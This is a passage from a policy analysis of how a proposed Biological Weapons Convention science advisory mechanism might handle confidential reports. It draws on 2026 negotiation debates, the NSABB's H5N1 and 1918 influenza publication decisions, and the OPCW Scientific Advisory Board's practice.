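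States Parties have also not settled who the reports are for. The International Science Council's *Strengthening science and technology under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) describes the mechanism's main purpose as sharing advice among States Parties, with whom it can build trust and "demonstrate transparency". It adds that the mechanism could encourage scientists outside the BWC to take part. Governments that received a confidential report could still regard the process as transparent, but outside scientists can't correct or act on a report they haven't seen.

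These gaps partly reflect how the negotiators have used their time. By 2023, they had spent more time on the mechanism's structure than on the form of its reports, according to the BioWeapons Prevention Project (BWPP), a civil society network. The 2026 argument about reporting was over when reports would arrive and who would receive them first, rather than what they should leave out.

### The trouble with enforcing a promise

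A debate on 18 August 2026 suggests that it would be hard to make the experts' confidentiality binding. Delegates were discussing a paragraph under which each expert should give the ISU a statement of any conflict of interest. The October 2025 draft had covered these statements and assurances of confidentiality in the same sentence. The two raise similar problems because in both cases an expert chosen by a government makes a promise to an international body that cannot easily check it.

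The Working Group's chair, Ambassador Meyer, repeatedly asked whether States Parties would blame the expert or the nominating government if an expert hid shares in a biological company. "There is no teeth in this," he said, according to the United Nations transcript. Cuba answered that nobody could create a mechanism to verify experts' statements. Germany recalled that earlier versions had included language on consequences, which delegates deleted during the talks.

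Russia saw no need for the paragraph. It argued that the nominating government should bear the responsibility, and warned that others could use groundless accusations to block an expert's work. India proposed a voluntary statement made in good faith, so that nobody could treat its absence as grounds for disqualification. Canada, France, Australia and others wanted to keep the paragraph. Canada's delegate, who has a scientific background, pointed out that scientists make such declarations all the time. The UK suggested that the head of the relevant body could review the membership of anyone who had submitted an inaccurate statement. Italy considered the damage to the reputations of the expert and the nominating state a significant safeguard in itself.

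Reputation may work fairly well as a safeguard against conflicts of interest, because the truth about a shareholding often comes out and the statement can be corrected. It protects confidentiality less well, because if a sensitive detail leaks from a meeting of 190 people, nobody may ever learn who passed it on, and a correction can't make the detail secret again.

### How often to report, and through whom

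The dispute over reporting began with a misunderstanding. On 18 August the chair asked delegates to remove the square brackets around the words "for consideration by the Review Conference" in a paragraph on the Reporting Committee's annual report. Negotiators use brackets to mark text they have not agreed on, so removing them meant approving the phrase. Several delegations thought they were agreeing to delete it. South Korea, France and Panama said afterwards that they had misunderstood, and the UK apologised for not objecting in time.

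The phrase mattered because the Review Conference meets only about every five years. The UK objected that a mechanism designed to advise on emerging science would be much less valuable if it "saves up five annual reports for a review conference". The United States proposed that the Reporting Committee send its advice to the Meeting of States Parties every year. Germany said more frequent reporting was basically the purpose of the mechanism, and Panama argued that States Parties could not wait five years for news of a fast-moving field.

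Russia relied on Article XII, which says the Review Conference should take account of new science. It accepted that the committee would write annual reports, but wanted the conference to consider them. It also objected that the American wording would reopen a separate dispute over the powers of the annual meeting. Cuba took a similar position. Russia's reading of Article XII is possible but not compelling, because the article doesn't forbid governments to consider new science before the conference.

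Iran's main concern was the order in which the bodies would act. It wanted everything the Reporting Committee produced to go first to the Review Group, where every State Party may have an expert. The group would consider the text and then send its own advice to the Review Conference. Germany pointed out that if the committee met after the Review Group but before the conference, the group might have no chance to consider the report.

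| Proposal in August 2026 | Timing of reports | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Russia and Cuba | Every year | Review Conference |
| United States, with support from the UK, France, Germany and South Korea | Every year | Meeting of States Parties |
| Iran | The year before a Review Conference | Review Group, which then advises the Review Conference |
| Niger | Every year, with a consolidated report the year before a Review Conference | Annual meeting or Review Group, then the Review Conference |
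| Compromise of 19 August | Every year, with a five-year compilation | States Parties, through the Review Group; Review Conference for the compilation |

Delegates reached the compromise the next day in a small private group led by Pakistan. According to CBW Events, they sent the committee's work "through the Review Group consistent with its terms of reference" and required that group to report to States Parties each year. Each camp got part of what it wanted. The UK and the United States got annual reports, Iran got the route through the larger body, and Russia got a formal role for the Review Conference.

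The compromise makes a warning more likely to arrive in time to be useful, but it also means more people will see it early. Under the 2025 draft, 25 experts could finish a report and send it to governments. Under the compromise, up to 190 experts may see the text before governments formally receive it. If the Review Group must also approve the text by consensus, any one member could block a warning.

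A five-year compilation would add a hazard even if each annual report were safe to publish separately, because it would show which concerns had grown, which had faded and which obstacles the experts still thought important.

Under the compromise, it is also still uncertain whether the report would be published. The American proposal would have put the report before an annual diplomatic meeting, whose plenary sessions are normally public. A report to "States Parties" could instead go directly to governments, with or without a public version.

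### Later revisions and the December 2026 session

Delegates have revised the October 2025 draft many times, so the final wording of any clause may differ. They marked text green once they had agreed it in a formal meeting and yellow once they had agreed it informally. About half the draft was green in December 2025, according to CBW Events. By the end of the August 2026 session, 93.5% was green or yellow, and on 27 August the ISU circulated a seventh revision (Rev.7) with all of that session's changes. Even green text is provisional, because States Parties are not bound by their agreement to any paragraph unless they agree on the whole document.

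In the United Nations' *5th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*, on 19 August, the chair read out the science paragraphs that were still unsettled: nine from the terms of reference and one from the regulations, Rule 3.2. In the 2025 numbering, Rule 3.2 lets a state without an expert send an observer. He did not list the clauses on openness, which are the rule on closed sessions and the code of conduct. Delegates had probably settled or dropped them by then, unless they fell under the arguments about consensus and the annual meeting, which he had set aside.

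Other August changes would affect what the experts reveal. In 2025 their first task was to "monitor, assess, and report" on relevant science. The version that the chair read out on 18 August added "identify" and "prioritize", which would make ranking dangers part of the mandate. A list of priorities would help governments with small budgets, but ranking dangers can create an attention hazard. Under the same sentence, the experts would report to States Parties "upon their request". If that wording stays, they may have less freedom to issue warnings on their own initiative.

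The choice of topics could also reveal what worries governments. Under another paragraph of the August draft, the Review Group would discuss topics that the Review Conference had assigned and any others that States Parties approved. If governments publicly add an unusually narrow topic to the agenda, they show their concern months before the experts start writing. A broad title such as "developments in AI and biology" would reveal much less.

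The Working Group opened its tenth and last scheduled session in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish its work. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* lists the science mechanism, international cooperation, and a path towards stronger compliance and verification among the topics under discussion. In a video message, António Guterres urged delegates to reach consensus on the report that week so that the 2027 Review Conference could receive it and States Parties could carry it out "without delay". The outcome was still undecided on the first day.

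If the delegates agree, the 2027 Review Conference still has to adopt their recommendations. The chair warned in August that some decisions might have to wait until the 2032 conference unless the 2027 conference could put them into effect at once, and wanted to find ways for it to do so. If the delegates fail to agree, Bencini, the president of the 2022 conference, fears that the process "risks imploding". Richard Guthrie has heard individual delegates wonder whether another forum might serve better, and he suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol as an obvious choice. A science body under the protocol would face the same publication problem, but the protocol has no equivalent of Article X's duty to share peaceful technology.

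### Why restrictions can look like technology denial

Developing countries often need to import biological equipment and materials, and the exporting country can refuse a licence if it fears misuse. Many exporters coordinate their controls through the Australia Group, an informal association of governments that most developing countries do not belong to. CBW Events describes the resulting dispute as perhaps the most challenging in the talks. For decades, some importing countries have wanted to be able to challenge a refusal, while exporting countries have wanted to keep the sovereign right to decide whether a sale might contribute to a biological weapon.

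The August argument concerned goods, but it extends easily to information. If the Advisory Mechanism put its most useful analysis in an annex that only approved readers could see, a government whose scientists were denied approval would be in much the same position as one whose order for laboratory equipment had been refused. It would have to trust somebody else's judgement of its intentions, perhaps without hearing the reasons, while still paying its share of the mechanism's costs.

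Many states stressed equal treatment in the August talks. India asked that any verification arrangements operate in an "equal and non-discriminatory manner for all states parties". Niger objected to a promise to give geography "due reflection" in choosing experts, which it considered a commitment only to make best efforts. "We want an actual outcome of equitable geographical representation," its delegate said, according to the United Nations transcript. Algeria, South Africa, Thailand, Iran and China were among the states that supported a reference to equitable geographical representation. The United States preferred to omit the disputed language on geography and gender.

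If most of the committee's 25 members came from countries with advanced biotechnology industries, a decision to withhold information from everyone else would look self-serving, even if the experts had good reasons. A more representative committee could make the same decision with more authority, though it would include members from countries that distrust one another.

Negotiators have also linked science advice to cooperation. They have been keeping the texts for the Advisory Mechanism and the cooperation mechanism parallel because some delegates think the two need equal prominence. In the 2025 draft, the group that manages cooperation would work with the Advisory Mechanism to identify discoveries that open "new avenues of cooperation". If States Parties restricted the science reports, the states that most want cooperation would probably ask for something in return.

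Governments that want to protect sensitive information can also cite the treaty, which forbids them to assist a weapons programme. They cannot verify that every reader of a report is complying with the ban. Guterres gave them a further argument on 7 December when he said that new tools were making biology's destructive power "more accessible, and faster to unleash than ever before". A detail that only a few laboratories could once have exploited becomes riskier to publish if more people can now use it to cause harm.

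These positions conflict less if States Parties distinguish between keeping information from the public and keeping it from one another. A confidential report that all 190 governments received on the same terms would not discriminate against any of them, though it would be hard to keep secret. A report that only some governments could read would be easier to protect but far harder to reconcile with Article X and with a mechanism meant to be "open to all States Parties". Equal access for governments would still leave out many people who could use the information. A university laboratory or vaccine company in a country with a small foreign ministry might never hear of a report its government had received.

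### Two precedents within the BWC

States Parties already choose whether to publish one kind of document, the annual declarations known as confidence-building measures. They have exchanged these declarations since 1987 to reduce suspicion about one another's activities. They cover matters such as high-containment laboratories, biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks and vaccine factories. At the 2006 Review Conference, States Parties agreed that the ISU would circulate the declarations electronically, but that nobody could pass on a state's information without its permission. Some governments publish their declarations, while others share them only with States Parties.

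Some governments publish their declarations every year, others share them only with fellow members, and many submit nothing. The BWC Working Group's 2025 draft calls complete reporting an "ultimate objective" and suggests that states in difficulty could submit partial declarations in the meantime. The ISU would also compile factual information about submissions so that governments could see overall trends. Outside researchers comparing national biodefence programmes can study the states that publish, but these may not be the ones that cause most concern.

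The declarations show that States Parties can accept two levels of access without seeing it as a breach of Article X. But that arrangement depends on each government deciding whether to publish facts about its own laboratories, and bearing the suspicion if it keeps them private. A joint scientific report has no single owner. If each State Party could withhold permission to publish, one government could keep the whole report from the public. Without that power, a government might lose control of sensitive information that its own expert had contributed in confidence.

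As part of the same exchange, States Parties agreed to encourage scientists to publish research directly related to the Convention in generally available journals. The aim was to show that biodefence laboratories had nothing to hide. The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines of 2021, a later code of conduct, are more cautious. Under them, scientists and journals should balance benefit and harm when they disseminate results. Academics in China and the United States developed the guidelines with the InterAcademy Partnership. A sentence in the 2025 draft welcomed them as a useful voluntary model, but the United States proposed deleting that sentence in August 2026. According to CBW Events, Iran wanted only to "take note" of the guidelines, while China would accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge".

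In the 1990s, negotiators drafted much fuller rules on confidentiality for a protocol that would have given the BWC an inspectorate. Inspectors would have visited laboratories and factories, where they could have learned trade secrets or details of a country's defences. The draft therefore had an article and an annex on confidentiality, modelled largely on those of the chemical weapons treaty. The new organisation could have requested only the information it needed. Its head would have been responsible for protecting that information, and its staff would have been bound to secrecy. The draft also set out procedures for investigating breaches and settling disputes.

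The United States rejected the protocol in July 2001 despite these rules. Its ambassador, Donald Mahley, told the negotiators that the text would put national security and confidential business information at risk. American officials had other objections as well, so better confidentiality rules alone might not have saved the protocol. Still, the episode suggests that governments and companies will hesitate to share sensitive material with an international body even when it has detailed rules and a professional staff to enforce them. The Advisory Mechanism would start with less protection than that, with three additional staff members and one sentence on closed sessions.

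The 1990s rules also addressed a different danger, which was harm to the information's owner, as when a competitor copies a company's production process. An information hazard can harm people who never owned the information, and the scientist who discovered it may be eager to publish. The owner's consent is a sensible test for releasing a trade secret, but not a method that could help someone make a weapon. States Parties could borrow the older provisions on staff duties and breaches, but they would have to write a separate test for which scientific details to withhold.

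## Publication decisions by national advisory boards

A few countries have had to decide which details to withhold from manuscripts. The best-documented decisions are American, and most of them ended in publication, partly because the US government has few legal ways to stop a scientist from publishing.

### The 1985 rule on fundamental research

In the early 1980s American officials worried that the Soviet Union was using university research to improve its weapons. A National Academy of Sciences study, chaired by the physicist Dale Corson, concluded in 1982 that much American technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that open scientific communication had contributed little to this transfer. In 1985 President Ronald Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, which made it policy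 that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted". Fundamental research means work whose results scientists ordinarily publish.

Under the directive, if national security requires control of research results, the government must use classification. The agency paying for the research decides whether to classify it before awarding the grant, and reviews its grants periodically. The agency may not otherwise restrict what researchers report, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, warned that the directive and its covering memorandum contained a loophole. The Congressional Research Service (2003) lists three kinds of law that control privately produced technical information: secrecy orders on patents, the Atomic Energy Act and export rules.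 The Atomic Energy Act restricts nuclear weapon designs from the moment anyone produces them, even if no official has classified them, but there is no equivalent law for biology.

Classification is poorly suited to biology. The US government can classify only information that it owns or controls, which rarely includes a foreign laboratory's manuscript. Surprising results also tend to appear long after the grant is awarded, too late for officials to consider them when funding the work. Only people with security clearance may read classified text, which excludes most of the vaccine makers and foreign health ministries that would use it. Officials who object to a biology paper can usually do little more than ask the authors or the journal to hold it back.

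Corson's conclusion may not apply to biological weapons either. The Soviet Union could buy or steal much of what it wanted, so journals mattered less. A small group without spies or purchasing agents may depend far more on journals.

### Two papers in 2005

In 2005 Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of Stanford University submitted a paper to the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Its mathematical model estimated how many people an attacker could poison by putting botulinum toxin into the American milk supply, and how much that number would fall with better safeguards. Stewart Simonson, an assistant secretary at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), asked the academy not to publish the paper, which he called a road map for terrorists.

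The journal held the paper for about a month while the academy's president, Bruce Alberts, and his colleagues discussed it with officials. It then published the paper in full, with an editorial by Alberts. He argued that the important facts were already public and that the analysis would help government and industry protect the food supply.

However, Wein and Liu had combined scattered figures into an estimate of which steps mattered most, and an attacker could not have found that estimate in the separate sources. Dairies and regulators could use the same estimate to see where a fairly cheap change would save the most lives. Because the milk industry could act on it, the case for publication was stronger than Alberts made it by arguing that the facts were public.

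No advisory board took part in the journal's decision. The US Department of Health and Human Services had created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) in March 2004, but Miller reported months later, in *Biosecurity a no-show*, that it still had no members. The journal had already decided when the board first met on 30 June 2005, a date given on the National Institutes of Health page *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*.

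The board's first real case came that autumn, when HHS asked for its advice on research about the 1918 influenza virus that *Nature* and *Science* were about to publish. The virus had killed tens of millions of people and had since disappeared. Jeffery Taubenberger's group had recovered its genetic sequence from preserved tissue, and a team led by Terrence Tumpey at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had used the sequence to rebuild the live virus. The board unanimously supported publication, judging that the benefits to public health outweighed the risk. It also asked for added text explaining why the work mattered and how the researchers had kept it safe.

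Donald Kennedy, then editor of *Science*, wrote that officials could advise a journal but could not stop it from publishing a paper they considered sensitive. Citing NSDD-189, he argued that a paper too dangerous to publish should be classified. But the technologists Ray Kurzweil and Bill Joy wrote in *The New York Times* that publishing the genome was extremely foolish.

Some of the promised benefits did appear. In 2010, Rafael Medina and colleagues reported that a vaccine against the 2009 pandemic strain protected mice from the 1918 virus. That result made the published sequence look less dangerous than it had in 2005, because many people had since gained some immunity to a related strain, but the board could not have known this when it voted.

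### The H5N1 influenza papers

By early 2012, about 600 people were known to have caught H5N1 bird flu since 2003, mostly from poultry, and more than half of them had died. The virus rarely spread from person to person. Two NIH-funded groups, Ron Fouchier's in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin, wanted to know whether it could evolve to spread more easily between people. Each produced a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people in influenza studies. Fouchier submitted his results to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

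The NSABB reviewed the manuscripts in the autumn of 2011. According to the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), members accepted that the experiments had settled the important question of whether H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals. But the details would enable others to make such a virus. In December the board advised the journals to publish the conclusions and leave out details that someone could directly misuse. *The NSABB Recommendations* (2012), an article in *mBio*, explains that the board gave the possible harm more weight than the benefits. The US government endorsed the advice and sent it to the researchers and journals.

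The government could not order the journals to comply. Alberts, who by then edited *Science*, said his response would depend on a written government plan for giving the missing information to responsible scientists who asked for it. In January 2012 leading influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, agreed to pause similar experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year.

In February the World Health Organization (WHO) convened 22 people in Geneva, many of them influenza specialists. They favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. Anthony Fauci, who represented the United States, told *The New York Times* that the decision was "not unanimous, but a very strong consensus", in remarks reproduced by the blog emptywheel. The American delegation did not join the consensus. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because influenza researchers had the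 most to gain from the data and few security specialists took part.

The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March. The authors had revised their manuscripts, and board members received unpublished information on the virus in the field and a classified security briefing. A committee under the Biological Weapons Convention would probably not receive such a briefing, because governments rarely share intelligence with 190 other countries.

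The board's test strongly favoured openness. It supported unrestricted communication unless somebody could directly misuse the information to create a significant risk in the near term, or the risk was so great that no benefit could justify it. The near-term condition suits a method that is ready to use better than a finding that becomes exploitable only a few years later.

The board unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further scientific clarification. The majority still said that Fouchier should not add information that would let someone build a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between mammals.

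The two sides disagreed about facts as well as values. The majority thought neither paper described a virus with both properties. The minority thought Fouchier's modified virus appeared to be as harmful as its natural parent, and that his paper would therefore be immediately useful to an attacker.

Board members also disagreed about whether defenders would use the data. The majority expected the mutations to help health officials judge which natural strains were dangerous and decide which vaccines to stockpile. The minority replied that a natural virus might evolve by a different route, so watching for these mutations could distract laboratories from more important ones. They added that existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible strain before it had spread. If the minority was right, publishing the mutations would bring little near-term benefit.

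The board explained this disagreement to the public without listing any mutations. This is encouraging for the Advisory Mechanism, whose experts would also record minority views. However, under the Mechanism's consensus rule, the board, which split 12 to 6 in favor of publication, could not have recommended either publishing or withholding the paper.

The board's reasons for the reversal are not fully public. It said that new evidence that the mutations were useful for surveillance had influenced it, but did not elaborate, according to *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal*, an article from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease news service at the University of Minnesota. Michael Osterholm, a board member who also directs CIDRAP, complained in a letter to NIH that the choice of speakers had favoured publication. Several things had changed since December, so outsiders cannot tell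 whether the new data, the pressure from abroad or the difficulty of redaction mattered most.

The board could only advise. Its recommendations went to NIH and then to the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, who accepted them in April. Collins (2012) announced her decision in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

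The epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Alison Galvani argued in May 2014 that such findings had limited value for surveillance, because the same mutation can have different effects in different strains. That December, Todd Davis and colleagues at the CDC wrote that the findings had helped them assess samples from H5N1 outbreaks. This is evidence about how useful the papers were to defenders, but nobody has comparable evidence about attackers. No publicly known attack has drawn on either paper, but very few groups attempt biological attacks, and an abandoned attempt may leave no trace. Similarly, nobody can identify an outbreak that grew worse because scientists lacked a withheld detail.

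The known cases are also an unusual sample. They became public because somebody objected to a paper that its authors still wanted to publish. The sample leaves out researchers who quietly dropped a risky paragraph or never submitted the paper, because those decisions left no record to study.

### Why redaction failed

The December 2011 advice depended on being able to send the full text to the people who needed it, but the US government still had no way to do this by March 2012. Keiji Fukuda, a senior WHO official, said after the Geneva meeting that participants could not settle who would hold the sensitive text or on what conditions it would be released. The NSABB called for a secure way to share such material with people who had "a legitimate need to know", and noted that many of the obstacles were legal.

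American export rules were one obstacle. The rules largely exempt research that scientists intend to publish, but a passage they agree to withhold may lose the exemption. Sending that passage to a colleague in Hanoi could then require a licence, although publishing it in *Nature* would not. Freedom-of-information law was another concern, because if a government agency held the full manuscripts, anyone could request them and the agency would need a legal ground to refuse.

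Deciding who should see the full results was harder still. Many of the laboratories with the best reason to see the mutations were in countries where H5N1 was circulating, such as Indonesia, Vietnam and Egypt. Fouchier had started with a virus from an Indonesian patient. In 2007 Indonesia had restricted access to its H5N1 samples, complaining that companies used them to make vaccines it could not afford. In 2011 WHO members agreed on a framework that tied virus sharing to fairer distribution of the benefits. Withholding the results from Indonesian scientists a few months later would have looked like a breach of that agreement. The NSABB feared that other countries would see the United States as censoring information useful to public health, and that international cooperation would suffer.

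Much of the sensitive information had already spread. Fouchier had described his main result at a conference in Malta in September 2011, and reviewers, editors and colleagues had seen the manuscripts. Redaction could still have protected the exact mutations, but it could not hide that the experiment had worked. After months of headlines about a forbidden paper, anyone interested could infer that the missing part was valuable.

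The board had no way to distribute the full text only to the health officials who might need it, so it had to choose between printing everything and withholding it from them. Some of the 12 members who voted for publication might have preferred a workable compromise. Custodians that could distribute restricted text now exist, but States Parties would have to agree on one, and on who may apply to it, before their experts wrote a restricted annex. Otherwise, the first serious dispute would probably lead to the same choice between publishing everything and withholding it.

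### The Dutch export licence

The Dutch government treated Fouchier's manuscript as an export. European Union rules control listed pathogens and certain technical information about them, and officials told him he needed a licence before sending the revised paper to *Science* in Washington. The rules exempt basic scientific research and information already in the public domain. Fouchier argued that his work was basic research and at first said he would send the paper without a licence. He then applied under protest, and the government granted the licence in late April 2012.

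Ron Fouchier's employer, Erasmus MC, went to court to establish that he had never needed an export licence to publish his H5N1 paper. A Dutch court ruled against Erasmus MC in 2013, partly because it considered the research too practical to count as basic. In 2015 an appeal court set that judgment aside on procedural grounds, because the medical centre had received its licence and so had no remaining interest in the case. The appeal court did not decide whether such a paper needs a licence.

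Kawaoka's paper went from Wisconsin to London without a comparable dispute. Two similar manuscripts received quite different legal treatment because their authors worked in different countries. Members of the Advisory Mechanism could have the same problem. The EU's current regulation, adopted in 2021, keeps the exemptions for basic research and public information, but a confidential passage about a weapons risk might qualify for neither. An expert from an EU country might then need a licence to send the passage to colleagues in Geneva, while a colleague from elsewhere could send it freely.

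### A sequence withheld until a treatment existed

Redaction was more practical for a supposedly new botulinum toxin reported in 2013. Jason Barash and Stephen Arnon, of the California Department of Public Health, had found it in a sick infant. They and the editors of the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* consulted federal agencies and agreed to withhold the toxin's genetic sequence until an effective antitoxin was available. Lewis and colleagues cite this as a case of excessive caution. The full NSABB did not meet on the case, since its list of meetings has none between November 2012 and October 2014.

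This omission was easier to manage than the one proposed for H5N1. The sensitive material was a single sequence, and few laboratories urgently needed it. One public laboratory held the bacterium and could decide who received samples. The restriction also had a condition for ending it, so the authors did not need dozens of governments to accept a permanent list of approved readers.

Withholding the sequence until a defence existed delayed the tests that could identify one, because laboratories needed the toxin to find out whether existing antitoxins worked. The tests showed that one did, which removed the reason for secrecy, and the sequence has since become public. A committee that withholds a detail until a defence exists could avoid this delay by immediately giving the material to at least one independent laboratory, which could check both the danger and the defence.

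### Germany's local committees

Germany relies mainly on scientists to regulate themselves. In 2014, after the H5N1 dispute, the German Ethics Council, which advises the government and parliament, recommended a law on dual-use research and a national commission to review the riskiest projects. The German Research Foundation, the country's main public research funder, and the Leopoldina, the national academy of sciences, preferred voluntary rules. They set up a Joint Committee on the Handling of Security-Relevant Research, which helps universities and institutes create their own ethics committees and advises them on difficult cases.

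A German researcher worried about a manuscript would normally go first to one of these local committees. Its members weigh the likely benefit against the risk of misuse and may suggest changing the experiment, delaying publication or leaving out a result. Their opinion generally has no legal force, since the German constitution protects freedom of research and the scientist remains responsible for the decision.

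The German system can catch a problem before anyone has written a paper, and the people judging it are close to the work. However, two universities may judge similar experiments differently. Most cases also never become public, so the German record offers much less detail than the NSABB's about how reviewers weigh one fact against another.

A voluntary opinion also offers little protection if a determined author disagrees with it. A scientist may still follow it, because ignoring colleagues can damage a career. But experts on a BWC committee would have weaker ties to one another, and a government might reward a member for disclosing something that embarrassed a rival.

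### US policy and the NSABB in 2026

From 2012, American policy focused on research before it produced a manuscript. On 29 March 2012, the day the NSABB began its second H5N1 meeting, the government told funding agencies to look for dual-use risks before and during projects. If other safeguards were not enough, an agency could ask for voluntary redaction, classify the work or stop funding it. The board supported this approach because changing an experiment is much easier than containing its results once people know them.

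Further rules followed in 2014, 2017 and 2024. In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning experiments that make a pathogen more harmful. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued on 20 July 2026, replaced the earlier dual-use policies and turned the suspension into a ban on federal funding. NSDD-189 is not on its list of replaced policies.

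The ban covers work with a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as a pathogen that spreads more easily, if serious harm to society could follow. Officials may count an information hazard, which the policy does not define, as such harm. They can therefore refuse to fund an experiment partly because of what people would learn from it, even if the laboratory could contain the organism safely.

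One of the seven outcomes is reconstructing an extinct pathogen. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, gives the 1918 influenza virus as an example. The US government would thus refuse to fund the kind of experiment whose publication the NSABB unanimously supported in 2005.

The rules for publication are much looser. If a journal asks, researchers must describe their precautions and any limits on information that their funder imposed. Editors "could consider" stricter review of papers on potentially dangerous work. The policy does not explain how a funder's limits would fit with NSDD-189, which forbids restrictions on unclassified fundamental research unless a statute provides for them. Editors and authors still make the final decision on publishing most finished papers.

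The ban does not cover purely computational research unless it involves a country, institution or person that the government considers a concern. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that officials will monitor AI in biology through an interagency group. A scientist could therefore keep funding for designing a dangerous virus on a computer, but the ban would apply if the scientist then proposed to make it.

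Lipsitch, who has long called for tighter controls, told the Chinese site's source that the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thought it was meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. About half of 40 projects suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The American Society for Microbiology also warned that the bans would weaken preparation for outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

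Agencies had until mid-November 2026 to issue guidance to research institutions, which have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees. The policy keeps the earlier suspension in place until the guidance and the new review system are ready.

A single federal review body is to assess potentially dangerous projects before agencies fund them. It must publish its recommendations each year, except for information that could compromise security. This could make the system more open than the previous one. *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that HHS did not always share key information about its risk reviews with the public. GAO recommended publishing more about how officials assess and reduce risks. Officials can often do this without describing a hazardous method.

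The new policy gives the NSABB no role, and the board had been losing influence for years. In 2014 officials replaced nearly half its members by email after it had gone more than a year without meeting (Begley and Morgan 2014). It later helped design the rules on gain-of-function research, and its March 2023 report proposed broader oversight. At the start of September 2026, NIH's page for the board listed only five voting members out of a possible 25 and no meeting since 21 November 2024. The page still showed a charter filed in April 2024, which was due to expire after two years unless renewed. Federal law requires the board to exist, but its charter covers advice on oversight policy and does not mention individual manuscripts.

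The board's last listed assignment was to recommend ways to reduce the risks of computational biology, including the "information hazards generated by published in silico research" (research done on a computer). The board was also asked to advise on how scientists should share AI models and datasets that could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. NIH lists no report from that work.

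## How the chemical weapons treaty body publishes scientific advice

The OPCW, the body that implements the chemical weapons treaty, has had a scientific advisory board since 1998 and publishes much of the board's work on its website. The board writes its own reports for governments, as the experts of the BWC's proposed Advisory Mechanism would, whereas the American NSABB judged manuscripts written by others. The OPCW's board is therefore the closest working example of what the BWC negotiators are trying to create.

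### How the board's advice reaches governments and the public

Under the *Terms of Reference of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2011), the OPCW's Director-General appoints the board's 25 members from States Parties' nominees. Members serve three-year terms, renewable once. The Director-General can also set up a temporary working group on a particular question.

The board advises the Director-General, who advises governments. Board members must go through the OPCW's permanent staff, the Technical Secretariat, to communicate formally with a government. According to OPCW (2019), the Director-General adds a response to each report, and States Parties receive both documents. The board's chair and vice-chair also brief governments in person, as they did at a session described by OPCW (2016).

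The Director-General sees the advice before 193 governments do, a role the BWC draft gives to nobody, but has little power to edit it. When a temporary working group finishes, the board may comment on the group's report but must attach it to its own annual report "without modification". This rule protects the experts from political rewriting. It also means they must remove any hazardous detail while drafting, because afterwards the OPCW could protect that detail only by restricting the whole report.

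The board adopts its reports by consensus and records minority views if members can't agree on the conclusions. Its rules don't require the OPCW to publish the reports, but the OPCW regularly does. The OPCW's website includes reports of the board's sessions, the large scientific reviews the board prepares for each Review Conference, and working group reports on subjects such as the convergence of chemistry and biology.

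The Director-General has also encouraged the board to turn its advice into journal articles so that scientists around the world would read it. The OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at Its Twenty-Eighth Session* (2019) lists articles on subjects including riot control agents, sample storage and the treatment of nerve agent injuries. Most of the articles concern protection, verification or the meaning of the treaty's terms, which are fairly safe subjects to publish on.

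Publication lets outsiders see when governments do not follow advice. In 1998 most members of the Scientific Advisory Board recommended that the treaty's controls treat the salts of a listed chemical the same as the chemical itself. Government experts did not support the idea in 2000 or 2004, but the board repeated it in OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology* (2012). Readers of that report can see that the disagreement had lasted 14 years. Governments could have forgotten a confidential recommendation much more easily.

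The board has also written openly about the OPCW's weaknesses. In the same 2012 report it wrote that inspectors had to send samples to specialist laboratories to analyse toxic chemicals outside the treaty's lists, which it called "a weakness in detecting the re-emergence of chemical weapons". An attacker could learn from the passage that an unlisted chemical would be harder to identify on site, though a competent attacker could have guessed this because the lists are public. The governments that would have to pay for better equipment needed to hear about the weakness from a source they trusted.

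### What the OPCW keeps confidential

The board meets in closed sessions, as the BWC experts would under their draft rules. The BWC's confidentiality rule requires nothing more, but the OPCW also has every member of the board or of a working group sign an individual secrecy agreement with the Director-General. When a meeting deals with confidential information, only staff whom the Director-General has specifically cleared may support it. The Director-General can dismiss a member who breaks confidentiality. These arrangements allow the OPCW to show its advisers classified documents, which would be much harder under the BWC.

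The secrecy agreements are based on the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its Confidentiality Annex makes the Director-General chiefly responsible for protecting information and requires the OPCW to request only the information it needs. Information is confidential if the state that supplied it designates it so, or if the Director-General judges that releasing it could damage that state or the mechanisms for carrying out the treaty. OPCW policy classifies such information as Restricted, Protected or Highly Protected, according to how much harm a leak would do. A Confidentiality Commission exists to settle disputes.

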